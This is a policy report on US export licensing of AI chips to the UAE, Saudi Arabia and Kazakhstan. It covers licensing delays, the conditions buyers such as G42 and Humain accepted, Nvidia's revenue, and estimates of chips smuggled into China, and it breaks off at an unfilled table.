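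BIS could also have reported a normal average processing time even if every large Gulf order had waited most of a year. If 200 of the applications processed in 2023 had taken 300 days instead of the average 38, the average would have risen by less than a day and a half.

### The slowdown of spring 2024

About six months after the license requirement took effect, Bloomberg reported that US officials had slowed licenses for large shipments of AI chips to the Middle East while they conducted a national security review of AI development in the region. The story, dated May 30, 2024 and carried by the trade publication AJOT, cited people familiar with the matter, who said officials had delayed applications or not responded to them over the previous several weeks. One of these people said the customers included buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

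The sources did not know how long the review would take. "Large shipment" had no fixed definition, so an exporter could not tell whether an order for 1,000 chips would fall under the review, or whether cutting it to 500 would help.

The sources were anonymous, and Nvidia, AMD, Intel and the chip startup Cerebras declined to comment. The Commerce Department did not deny the slowdown. It said that it carried out "extensive due diligence through an interagency process" for the most advanced technologies and that its highest priority was national security.

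According to the sources, officials wanted time to develop a strategy for the use of advanced chips abroad, including who would manage and secure the data centers where companies trained AI models. They were partly worried that Chinese companies would rent the chips, and the best time to get promises about customers was before the chips shipped. Kendler, who ran export licensing at BIS, had held talks in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait that month. Licenses were also a major issue in the negotiations over Microsoft's planned $1.5 billion investment in G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company.

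The presumption of approval set no deadline, so BIS did not formally break its own policy by waiting. Some applications may also still have been within the 90-day limit, since Bloomberg described delays of several weeks. But the presumption became much less useful to large buyers, because they could no longer plan on receiving a license. Officials had in effect begun to treat big orders as a separate category without publishing a rule.

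The United States had good reason to settle the terms before the chips shipped. Once tens of thousands of them were in Abu Dhabi, it could threaten to withhold future shipments but could not easily get those chips back. BIS could still have published a size threshold or announced that it would review orders above a certain size case by case. Exporters would then have known which sales were likely to run into trouble, and officials would have had just as much time to negotiate.

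Bloomberg's report did not mention Central Asia, so it is not evidence that Kazakh or Uzbek buyers faced the same delays. Officials were concentrating on high-volume sales, so smaller Gulf orders may have gone through normally.

Later in 2024, BIS created the Data Center Validated End User authorization to reduce case-by-case licensing. It allowed approved data centers abroad to receive chips without a separate license for each shipment.

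### Processing times, staff and pending cases

Official figures cover all the goods that BIS licenses, from firearms to supercomputers. The table combines GAO's count for 2023 with BIS figures for 2024 and 2025. The 38-day average for 2023 is from an earlier annual report, as cited in an April 2026 Bloomberg story that Transport Topics republished as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

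| Period | Applications processed | Average processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2023 | 37,943 | 38 days |
| Calendar year 2024 | Not given | 60 days |
| Calendar year 2025 | About 30,500 | 62 days |

Critics of the Trump administration have usually compared 2023 with 2025. In a letter of July 29, 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren contrasted the 38 days in 2023 with the 62 in 2025 and wrote that BIS's work appeared to have "ground to a halt" under its current leaders. She did not mention the figure for 2024. If BIS's figure for that year is right, 22 of the 24 additional days had been added by the end of 2024, before Trump returned to office.

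The averages may make 2025 look better than it was because they cover only applications that BIS had finished processing. A case waiting since February and still open in December would not have raised the 2025 average. Judging the backlog would also require the number of pending cases and how long they had been open.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives neither figure in the main text of its 2025 report, and it gives no separate processing time for AI chips. One company or group commenting on the October 2022 rule had asked for this kind of detail in any licensing data BIS released, namely how many applications were pending, returned without action or approved with restrictive conditions. BIS called the request "somewhat outside the scope" of the rule.

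The public evidence on pending cases comes mainly from journalists. The Standard's *Uncertainty around Nvidia chip exports to Beijing* cited a summer 2025 Reuters report that thousands of applications had stalled. Maritime Professional reported that a US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. Neither outlet said how many of the stalled applications were for chips going to the Gulf.

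The workload of licensing staff had been growing for years. The part of BIS that reviews applications had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, GAO found, although the number of applications processed rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023. BIS's total budget roughly doubled from 2013 to 2024, but the new positions went mostly to enforcement and to an office that protects US communications networks and their supply chains. BIS also had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

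BIS began losing staff in 2025. Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of the 218 employees in its licensing and rulemaking unit had left by April 2026, including at least 15 licensing officers, according to Transport Topics. The director responsible for semiconductor licensing had also left. BIS as a whole had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a drop of 19 percent. BIS received a 23 percent budget increase for fiscal year 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement jobs.

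### Delay by policy and delay by lack of capacity

Some of the 2025 delay was deliberate. BIS began pausing many license reviews around February 5, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). An industry official with more than two decades of experience said, "I've never seen them stop like this," and said the hold had frustrated licensing officers. The officers were at work, but their superiors had told them to wait. The pause was still in effect in March and lasted for months, according to a person familiar with it and photographs of a licensing officer's instructions that Bloomberg examined.

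When processing resumed, senior officials became more involved. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final say. BIS handles more than a hundred licenses a day, many of them routine, and Kessler's predecessors had rarely intervened in individual cases. Companies that complained about delays said Kessler told them to call him to get a license approved.

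In the same story, a person familiar with BIS's operations called the description of Lutnick's role false and said that closer control by the administration had not caused a backlog. Kessler reportedly told staff in February 2026 that there was no pause and that the statistics showed no change. A White House spokesman defended the "hands-on approach" and said the government had stopped "rubberstamping" decisions that affected national security.

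Some delays had little to do with a decision to scrutinize exports more closely. A 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 slowed reviews at Commerce and the other departments. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, cites the shutdown and staff turnover among the reasons for slower licensing.

The numbers do not show how much each cause contributed. BIS processed about 20 percent fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023, and its workforce shrank by a similar proportion, as would be expected if a lack of staff limited processing. But companies also filed 15 percent fewer applications in 2025 than in 2024, according to the person familiar with BIS's operations, which should have made it easier for the remaining staff to keep up. The long pause early in the year would also have reduced the number processed, even if nobody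 had left.

Exporters cared more about the length of the wait than its cause. The Semiconductor Industry Association wrote to the Commerce Department that the delays "undermine U.S. competitiveness" and had held up billions of dollars in exports. Its members reported waiting an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licenses to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom.

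The association's 76-day average is a poor guide to processing times for the Gulf. The person familiar with BIS's operations said chips going to allies need a license only if they could be used in missiles or if the buyer is on a US blacklist. If so, the average came from a small and unusually difficult group of cases. No comparable figure is public for the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Kazakhstan.

Nvidia's attempt to sell its H20 chip to China shows that licenses can be delayed even after political leaders have agreed to a sale. Nvidia said on July 14, 2025, that the government had assured it of licenses, and Lutnick and other officials confirmed that sales could go ahead. Weeks later, BIS had still issued none, according to Maritime Professional. China was a much more contentious destination than the Gulf, so the case does not show how officials treated Gulf orders at the time.

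Policy was probably the main cause of delay for the largest Gulf orders. Officials had slowed them in the spring of 2024, before the staff losses and while licensing for other goods continued. BIS later granted licenses to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi AI company, after agreements between governments. More licensing officers could have prepared those cases faster but could not have decided what terms the United States would accept. Staff shortages probably mattered more for small buyers, such as a company in Almaty that wanted a few servers and had no government negotiating for it.

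In its July 2026 rule on the UAE, BIS said it intended to "favorably review" applications to export chips and servers there if they involved MGX, an Emirati technology investor. It did not promise to decide those applications by any particular date.

In her letter, Warren also asked whether the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which handle disputes between departments, were meeting regularly. She cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely despite the 90-day limit. She gave no evidence that the committees had stopped meeting, but if they had, a disagreement between departments could have blocked an application without anyone formally refusing it.

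### The legal basis after 2023

The license requirement for the Gulf and Central Asia stayed in force while its legal basis changed. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule set a worldwide requirement that companies had to follow from May 15 of that year, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, but days before that date BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS promised to rescind the rule formally and replace it, but Holland & Knight noted in June 2026 that the replacement had still not appeared. GAO issued a decision on the non-enforcement policy on May 12, 2026, and the law firm Pillsbury then warned that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that companies had to judge the risk of ignoring it. A new BIS rule ended this uncertainty on November 19, 2026, by restoring the 2023 requirement, as Morrison Foerster noted. None of these changes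 generally allowed suppliers to ship H100s to Saudi Arabia or Kazakhstan without a license.

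## The conditions Gulf buyers accepted to get chips

Once shipments of H100s to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh required a license, US officials could attach conditions to their approval or leave an application pending until the buyer changed its conduct. G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, has the longest public record of meeting American demands. It gave up Chinese equipment and investments in 2023 and 2024, waited until November 2025 for a large US approval of its own, and from July 2026 could receive chips without individual licenses.

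### What a license can demand

BIS can attach conditions to an export license, which bind the exporter and, through the exporter, the buyer. It keeps individual licenses confidential, so the exact terms for most Gulf data centers are unknown. A license for 10,000 chips might require them to stay in a named building and forbid the operator from renting them to Chinese companies. It might also set standards for guards and network security, require regular reports on where the chips are, and bar any resale without further permission. Conditions can be stricter than the general rules on reexport. For example, they can bar the operator from moving chips to another site in the same city.

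Officials have more influence over a buyer that will need more chips later. In November 2025 G42 secured 35,000 chips, enough for the first phase of its new campus, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025). Talal Al Kaissi, who had negotiated for G42 with the Commerce Department, said the campus was "going to require a lot more." He was flying back to Washington that weekend. Breaking its promises on the first 35,000 chips would put the rest of G42's campus at risk.

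Delay can have a similar effect without any written terms. During the slowdown of spring 2024, buyers with data centers under construction had a reason to offer safeguards before officials had decided what to ask for. The pressure works only if the buyer has no good alternative supplier.

### G42's break with China

In November 2023 The New York Times, citing anonymous officials, reported a US fear that American technology would pass through G42 to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House select committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. G42 denied the allegations against it. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) still referred to an "alleged history of technology transfers to China." None of these accusations came with public proof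 that G42 had passed on advanced AI chips.

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Early in 2024 he said it had sold its Chinese investments, which had included a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. His statements are the best evidence that G42 changed course, but outsiders could not inspect its data centers to confirm that the equipment was gone.

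A formal bargain between G42 and Washington is harder to establish. The Russian technology site ServerNews reported in *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026) that G42 was believed to have agreed with the US administration to end all dealings with China in return for advanced chips. Neither government has published such an agreement.

Xiao announced the hardware change a month after the October 2023 rule took effect, which suggests that the license requirement mattered. But G42 also had reason to fear the Entity List, a much harsher measure, and it wanted American partners. In remarks quoted in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, Xiao later described "a journey of over two years" to convince Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and others that G42 was reliable. The requirement probably strengthened existing pressures, and its separate effect cannot be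 measured.

### Microsoft's investment and its licenses

Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined the G42 board that year. The investment came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, this is a binding agreement between two private companies, which developed it in consultation with the US and UAE governments and members of Congress from both parties.

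Microsoft says the agreement ensures that both companies meet or exceed US standards in areas such as cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and data protection. It also covers "know your customer" practices, in which a provider checks who is really renting its computers. A private contract could therefore cover rentals to Chinese developers, which US rules at the time generally did not restrict.

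More is publicly known about the topics the agreement covers than about its specific terms. Microsoft said it had built a compliance system based on industry practice and auditing standards. In that account, it did not explain how US officials could independently check G42's conduct or what would happen if G42 broke the agreement.

In 2024, Microsoft became one of the few companies to get licenses for the UAE from the Biden administration, according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*. The licenses let Microsoft build up A100s, H100s and H200s there with the combined power of 21,500 A100s. Microsoft credited the "substantial work" it had done to meet strict security conditions. In September 2025, the Trump administration licensed it to ship newer Nvidia GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. Those licenses required "updated and stringent technology safeguards,"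 which Microsoft did not list.

Counting in A100s makes the second license look larger than it was. Microsoft did not give its conversion rate, but Nvidia's B200, which is similar to the processors in the GB300, has about 7.2 times the TPP of an A100. At that rate, 60,400 A100s equal about 8,400 of the newer chips.

Both sets of licenses were for chips in Microsoft's own data centers. G42 gained a partner with more computing power but still had no large license of its own. Smith called the 2025 approval a "first step" toward Emirati access, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access*. He also said G42 had made "enormous progress" on the systems needed to comply with US law. Smith knew G42 well, but his assurance was not independent because he sat on its board and Microsoft owned part of it.

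### The agreements of May 2025

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and Emirati governments unveiled the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership and a planned 5-gigawatt data center campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described the campus as the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* reported that the first part of the project would probably hold 100,000 Nvidia chips.

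The UAE promised investment as well as safeguards. Under the framework, Emirati companies were to expand their investments in American digital infrastructure, including OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an official Emirati statement on mohamedbinzayed.ae. Investing in American data centers does not keep chips in Abu Dhabi from reaching China, so this condition went beyond the purpose BIS gave for the license requirement in 2023.

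The AI announcements in Saudi Arabia in May 2025 were mainly commercial. The kingdom launched Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, and Nvidia said it would supply Humain with 18,000 GB300 chips in a first phase. The US and Saudi governments signed their own AI partnership in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington.

### Chips announced, licensed and delivered

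None of the May announcements was a license, and the first approvals reported under the UAE agreement went to American companies. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025), citing anonymous sources, reported in October that BIS had recently licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for customers such as Oracle to use in the UAE.

On November 19, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, provided that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements." The department did not publish the requirements. Some details may have remained open at the time, since BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements."

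The table gives the public figures up to early December 2026. "Licensed" means the most a company could receive under an approval, which may be much more than it has received.

| Buyer | Chips announced | Chips licensed | Reported delivered or in use | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, UAE | No overall total | 2024: equivalent of 21,500 A100s; September 2025: 60,400 more | The first 21,500, by November 2025 | Cybersecurity, national security and technology safeguards |
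| Oracle and other US companies, UAE | No separate total | By October 2025: several billion dollars' worth, according to anonymous sources | No public figure | Not public |
| G42, UAE | May 2025: probably 100,000 for the first part of Stargate UAE, shared with partners | November 2025: up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent; no individual license needed from July 2026 | First batch by May 2026, number not given | Security and reporting; exemption expires in April 2027 |
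| Humain, Saudi Arabia | May 2025: 18,000; November 2025: 600,000; October 2026: about 27,000 | November 2025: up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | AMD systems in use by August 2026, number not given | Security and reporting |

There is little evidence of delivery. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said a first batch had arrived and more chips were on the way. Gulf News' *Al Otaiba* linked the shipment to the November approval but gave no quantity. If that link is right, G42 received the first batch up to six months after the approval and about a year after the May 2025 agreement.

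Humain was using AMD's MI355X chips in Saudi Arabia to serve customers by the end of August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). These chips may have counted toward Humain's allowance, since the Commerce Department approved the "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300s and did not limit Humain to Nvidia chips.

The table omits Aleria, another Abu Dhabi company, because its figures are hard to interpret. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) reported an expansion that included a new data center in the United States, so some of the 16,000 chips may not have needed an export license.

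On the day of the November approval, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, 17 times the number its license allowed it to import, according to Hancock (2026) in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*. The plan that Humain and Nvidia announced in October 2026, for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, would fit within the license unless Humain had already used too much of it. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 of those megawatts were for an unnamed American customer. Humain also needs financing, and in November it was still raising money, including $667 million in deals described in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

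The Abu Dhabi campus was behind the UAE Embassy's schedule, which had 500 megawatts coming online in 2026. In December, G42's data center company, Khazna, announced that it had finished the first two buildings, with room for 200 megawatts. They were only entering commissioning, the testing stage before normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported that Khazna was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, another emirate.

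The 35,000 chips licensed to G42 would probably not fill the two buildings. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) that 200 megawatts could support computing power equal to 253,000 H100s. If each licensed chip is a B200, which equals about 2.3 H100s, 35,000 chips equal only about 80,000 H100s. That figure would double if the Commerce Department counted each of Nvidia's two-processor GB300 modules as one chip, but it would still fall short. Either the first phase that Semafor described is smaller than the two buildings, or chips licensed to companies such as Oracle will fill the rest.

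### License-free access for G42

In July 2026 BIS replaced individual licensing with a list of approved recipients for part of the Emirati market. The two Emirati companies on the list are G42 and its subsidiary Core42, according to the Federal Register. The American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. A supplier can ship without a license only if the final recipient and every end user are approved. Other companies can apply to join, and the Commerce Secretary is supposed to consult the Secretary of State and the national security adviser and decide within 30 days.

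BIS gave the Emirati companies less than it gave the American ones. G42 and Core42 can receive AI chips, but their approval does not let them use another exception that covers some military and space goods. The approval also expires automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. To keep it, they must either "become U.S. companies" by that date, which BIS did not explain how to do, or apply for a new authorization.

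The expiry date preserves some of the government's influence. Officials no longer examine each shipment to G42, but they can review the company's conduct after nine months, when G42 will still want chips for most of a 5-gigawatt campus. But G42 could import a great many chips in the meantime.

Humain received no such exemption, so it still depends on licenses and is therefore more exposed to politics in Washington. After a change of leadership at Nvidia in November 2026, members of Congress renewed their push to add chip-control bills to the annual defense bill, and Hancock reported that Gulf governments were worried about slower approvals. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expected Nvidia to honor its Gulf contracts but to pay more attention to checks on how buyers used the chips.

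### Did the requirement draw Gulf companies away from China?

G42 is the main evidence that the license requirement led Gulf buyers to give up Chinese hardware. The company says it did so, and it later received American chips. Humain's case doesn't show whether the requirement had this effect, because the company began in 2025, when buying American chips already meant satisfying US officials, and it had no earlier Chinese business to give up.

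The July 2026 relaxation is weaker evidence, because G42's conduct was only one possible reason for it. In the Federal Register, BIS also praised the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury, the US military campaign against Iran. ServerNews, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the decision followed Emirati help in that war. It also noted a possible conflict of interest, because Middle Eastern investors, some of them Emirati, planned to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company in which Trump held a stake. This does not show that the investment influenced BIS, but it makes it harder to treat the new status as a reward for keeping chips away from China.

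Critics also doubt that anyone can verify whether G42 is keeping its promises. An inspector can see whether Huawei servers have been removed, but a Chinese developer can rent computing power through a company with no obvious link to China. To address this, G42 is piloting a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. According to the UAE Embassy, the system uses cryptography to track every job on a cluster and lets US partners see in real time who is using American chips. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional committee that it gave "an unprecedented level of transparency."

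If the system works as the embassy describes, it would give officials much more information than an occasional inspection. But Helberg also called it voluntary, and a record of which account ran a job does not show who is behind the account, so someone still has to investigate the customer. The Capitol Forum reported in July 2026 that the head of BIS had described the agency's enforcement staff as too small, even as the agency gave G42 license-free access. The best reply to these concerns is that a few large operators are easier to watch than hundreds of traders, and that G42 would lose far more than a small reseller if officials caught it cheating.

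Large clusters abroad also carry risks unrelated to diversion. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states hosting American forces, damaging two Amazon data centers in the UAE. A month later its armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a target and showed how close the site is to Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on six unnamed people, that the UAE now planned to spread the campus over smaller sites, some underground. Reuters could not establish whether the Emirati authorities had approved the plan.

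Spreading the chips across more sites would make them harder to destroy but would give inspectors more places to visit. Supporters of the Gulf projects reply that the United States needs the region's resources. Brett McGurk, a former White House coordinator for the Middle East, argued in remarks quoted by the embassy that winning in AI takes partners with "massive capital" and ready access to energy. McGurk now advises Cisco, one of the companies behind Stargate UAE. Capital and energy are reasons Americans might want to build in the Gulf, but they do not reduce the danger from Iranian missiles.

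Another objection is that American delays could push Gulf buyers toward Chinese suppliers. Huawei tried to sell its AI chips to the UAE while US concerns about G42 persisted, according to ServerNews. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, has argued that Gulf data centers built with American companies would help the United States compete with China in Africa and South Asia as well. The institute's memo on the November 2025 approvals, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), describes them as part of a wider policy of "Compute Diplomacy."

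G42's behavior so far suggests that the risk of delays pushing buyers toward Chinese hardware was smaller than critics feared. Almost two and a half years passed between Xiao's announcement and the first reported delivery under G42's own approval, and there is no public sign that G42 returned to Chinese hardware. Al Otaiba said in May 2026 that the UAE was "not hedging," though as an ambassador seeking more chips from Washington, he had a strong incentive to say so. G42 also had reasons to be patient that other buyers lacked, including a partnership with Microsoft and a government negotiating on its behalf, so a smaller company facing the same wait might well have turned to Huawei.

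The requirement probably helped move G42 away from China, because it made sales of American chips subject to US approval at a time when G42 wanted those chips more than anything Chinese companies could offer. It is much less certain whether G42 has kept all its promises.

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan has come closest to a comparable arrangement in Central Asia. In November 2025, OpenAI, Nvidia, the Kazakh company Freedom Holding and a Kazakh ministry signed a memorandum covering up to $2 billion in advanced AI chips, according to the International Trade Administration's *C5 1 Commercial Deal Zone Announcements* (2025). Cutler (2025), in *Kazakhstan Turns from Pipelines to Processors*, described the country's computing plans as a way to diversify away from oil, gas and transit. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev announced the Data Center Valley project in January 2026, and another agreement followed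 with Nvidia and the AI infrastructure company Firebird, according to The Times of Central Asia.

The office of Kazakhstan's Prime Minister put the planned investment at $10 billion and the number of chips at 100,000, including GB300s and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, visited in October and called the country an emerging AI hub (Kemelova, 2026, *NVIDIA CEO Sees Kazakhstan as Emerging AI Hub During First Visit*).

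AiSeek's *Firebird.ai Secures Nvidia Licence for 45,000 GPUs in Kazakhstan* (2026) reports that Firebird has obtained an export license for 45,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300. That would be more than the Commerce Department approved for either G42 or Humain in November 2025. But AiSeek publishes machine-written news summaries, and BIS has not announced the license, so the figure needs better confirmation. There is no public report that the chips have arrived.

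Kazakhstan has made far fewer public commitments than G42. It has signed the nonbinding Pax Silica declaration, but neither government has published security terms for the Firebird project, and there is no known equivalent of G42's monitoring system or its agreement with Microsoft. The Kazakh government expects the project to earn at least $3 billion a year from exports. Security terms would matter because those exports involve renting computing power to foreign customers, whose identities someone would have to check.

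In November 2026, Kazakhstan's President Tokayev expressed support for the Russian companies Sberbank and Yandex in the Kazakh market, according to *Казахстан посилює співпрацю у сфері ШІ з росією* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Sberbank is under US sanctions. The report does not show that either company will use the licensed chips, but US officials who wanted Kazakhstan to make a choice like G42's would have to ask about Russian partners as well as Chinese ones. No large chip license is publicly known for Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan or Uzbekistan.

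## Effects on sales and on diversion to China

Nvidia's data center sales to China fell sharply after the October 2023 rule, but its total data center revenue kept rising because demand elsewhere was strong. The company's accounts do not show how its sales in the Gulf or Central Asia changed. Smugglers kept moving advanced chips into China, probably hundreds of thousands in 2024 and 2025. When prosecutors have named a transit country, it has usually been one in Southeast Asia that the 2023 rule did not cover.

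### Nvidia's revenue

On November 21, 2023, four days after the rule took effect, Nvidia told investors that China and the other affected destinations had accounted for about a quarter of its data center revenue. It expected sales there to "decline significantly" that quarter, but expected growth in other regions to more than offset the decline (King 2023, *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations like China*). Chief financial officer Colette Kress said the company's revenue forecast would have been higher without the new rules on shipments to China.

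Sales to China fell as predicted. In February 2024 Kress said that China now supplied a "mid-single-digit percentage" of data center revenue and would probably supply a similar share in the following quarter (Lim, 2024, *Nvidia’s China sales are down to a ‘mid-single-digit percentage’*). Washington had not granted Nvidia any license to ship restricted products to China. Nvidia attributed the drop to US licensing requirements in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*. The revenue total for the earlier quarter comes from Nvidia's November results (Nvidia, 2023).

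| Quarter | Data center revenue | Reported share | Destinations in that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2023 | $14.51 billion | About a quarter, the usual level up to then | China and all other affected countries |
| November 2023 to January 2024 | $18.40 billion | Mid-single digits | China alone |

A quarter of $14.51 billion is about $3.6 billion, and 5 percent of $18.40 billion is about $0.9 billion. The $2.7 billion difference is only a rough guide to what Nvidia lost, because the first figure covers more than 40 countries, while the second, from February, covers only one and doesn't reflect changes in sales to the Gulf.

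The two statements suggest that the Gulf and Central Asia were small markets in 2023. Lim notes that Nvidia had earlier put China's share alone at as much as a quarter. If China accounted for nearly all of the combined quarter, the other destinations accounted for little. This fits Nvidia's remark in August 2023 that the Middle East requirement did not affect a meaningful part of its revenue.

However, "about a quarter" is imprecise, and one percentage point of data center revenue in that fiscal quarter was $145 million. That would have bought 5,800 H100s at $25,000 each, the price implied by figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling. Those chips could have equipped a large data center in Abu Dhabi, even though the amount was too small for Nvidia's investors to notice.

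### Why the accounts cannot isolate the Gulf or Central Asia

Sales to the affected countries are hard to measure because Nvidia groups those countries in its reporting and assigns sales by billing location. If an American cloud company paid for H100s from its head office and installed them in Riyadh, the sale counted as American. Many Gulf buyers probably bought finished servers from a manufacturer such as Supermicro, in which case Nvidia's customer was the manufacturer or one of its suppliers.

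The chip shortage also hid the rule's effect. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in February 2024 that the company had to "allocate fairly" among its customers. If a license to ship 1,000 H100s to Abu Dhabi stalled, Nvidia could sell them to a buyer in Texas for the same revenue. The Abu Dhabi buyer would lose months of computing time, but Nvidia's results would not show it. Rising revenue is therefore good evidence that the rule did Nvidia little immediate harm, but almost no evidence of how much it harmed Gulf buyers.

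Customs records would be a better measure because they show where goods are shipped rather than where they are billed. They could be used to compare monthly imports of AI servers by the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan in the year before November 2023 with those in the year after. It is still unclear whether these imports fell.

Even good customs figures would be hard to interpret. Gaming cards and data center chips can share a customs category, and one large project can multiply a small country's imports in a single month. The UAE also re-exports much of what it imports, so its import figures overstate local use. If suppliers rushed out deliveries before the rule took effect, that would raise imports before the rule and lower them afterward, making the requirement look more restrictive than it was.

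Company statements show that large shipments arrived under the new license requirements, including Microsoft's chips in the UAE and the first batch for G42, but neither company published a figure for 2022 or early 2023 for comparison.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

There is no direct count of chips smuggled into China, so researchers extrapolate from what prosecutors and journalists have found. The three main public estimates cover all smuggling routes.

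| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, using CNAS for 2024 | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, simulated smuggling through small purchases by shell companies and large purchases by cloud companies acting as fronts. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. In the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the computing power that China acquired that year for training AI models. The table shows Epoch AI's more precise version of CNAS's range.

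The other two estimates convert different chips into H100 equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one H100, measured by peak speed on 8-bit numbers. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, warns that this measure ignores memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

Epoch AI estimated diversion to China in two ways, from the chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from the chips arriving in China. For the first estimate, it collected allegations from 2024 and 2025 totaling about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then adjusted for false reports, missing chips that might never have reached China, and undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that about a quarter of all diversion had been detected.

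The estimate depends heavily on the share of diverted chips that investigators are assumed to have found. In a simplified version of the calculation, halving the figure for one large case with weak evidence, cutting another by a quarter and discounting the sum for reporting errors leaves about 150,000 H100 equivalents. If investigators found a quarter of all diverted chips, the total is about 600,000, fairly close to Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for this method. The total would be about 300,000 if they had found half.

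Epoch AI also made an estimate from the sellers' end, multiplying the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might handle in a year, which gave a median of 700,000 chips. The two methods gave similar results, which is encouraging. The agreement among the three organizations is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed parts of CNAS's model of sellers.

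Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose from about 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. Their combined computing power roughly tripled because smugglers switched to newer, faster models. Epoch AI attributes part of the growth to the April 2025 US restriction on Nvidia's H20, a chip that Chinese companies had been buying legally.

None of these totals includes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there. They planned to take the finished models home.

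### Prosecutions and investigations by transit country

Epoch AI does not break down its total by transit country, so evidence on routes comes from individual cases and trade records. The table lists the main cases with a public value or quantity. Some defendants in the American cases have pleaded guilty, but prosecutors have not yet proved most of the allegations in court.

| Case | Alleged scale | Transit country | Did the 2023 rule cover it? |
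|---|---|---|---|
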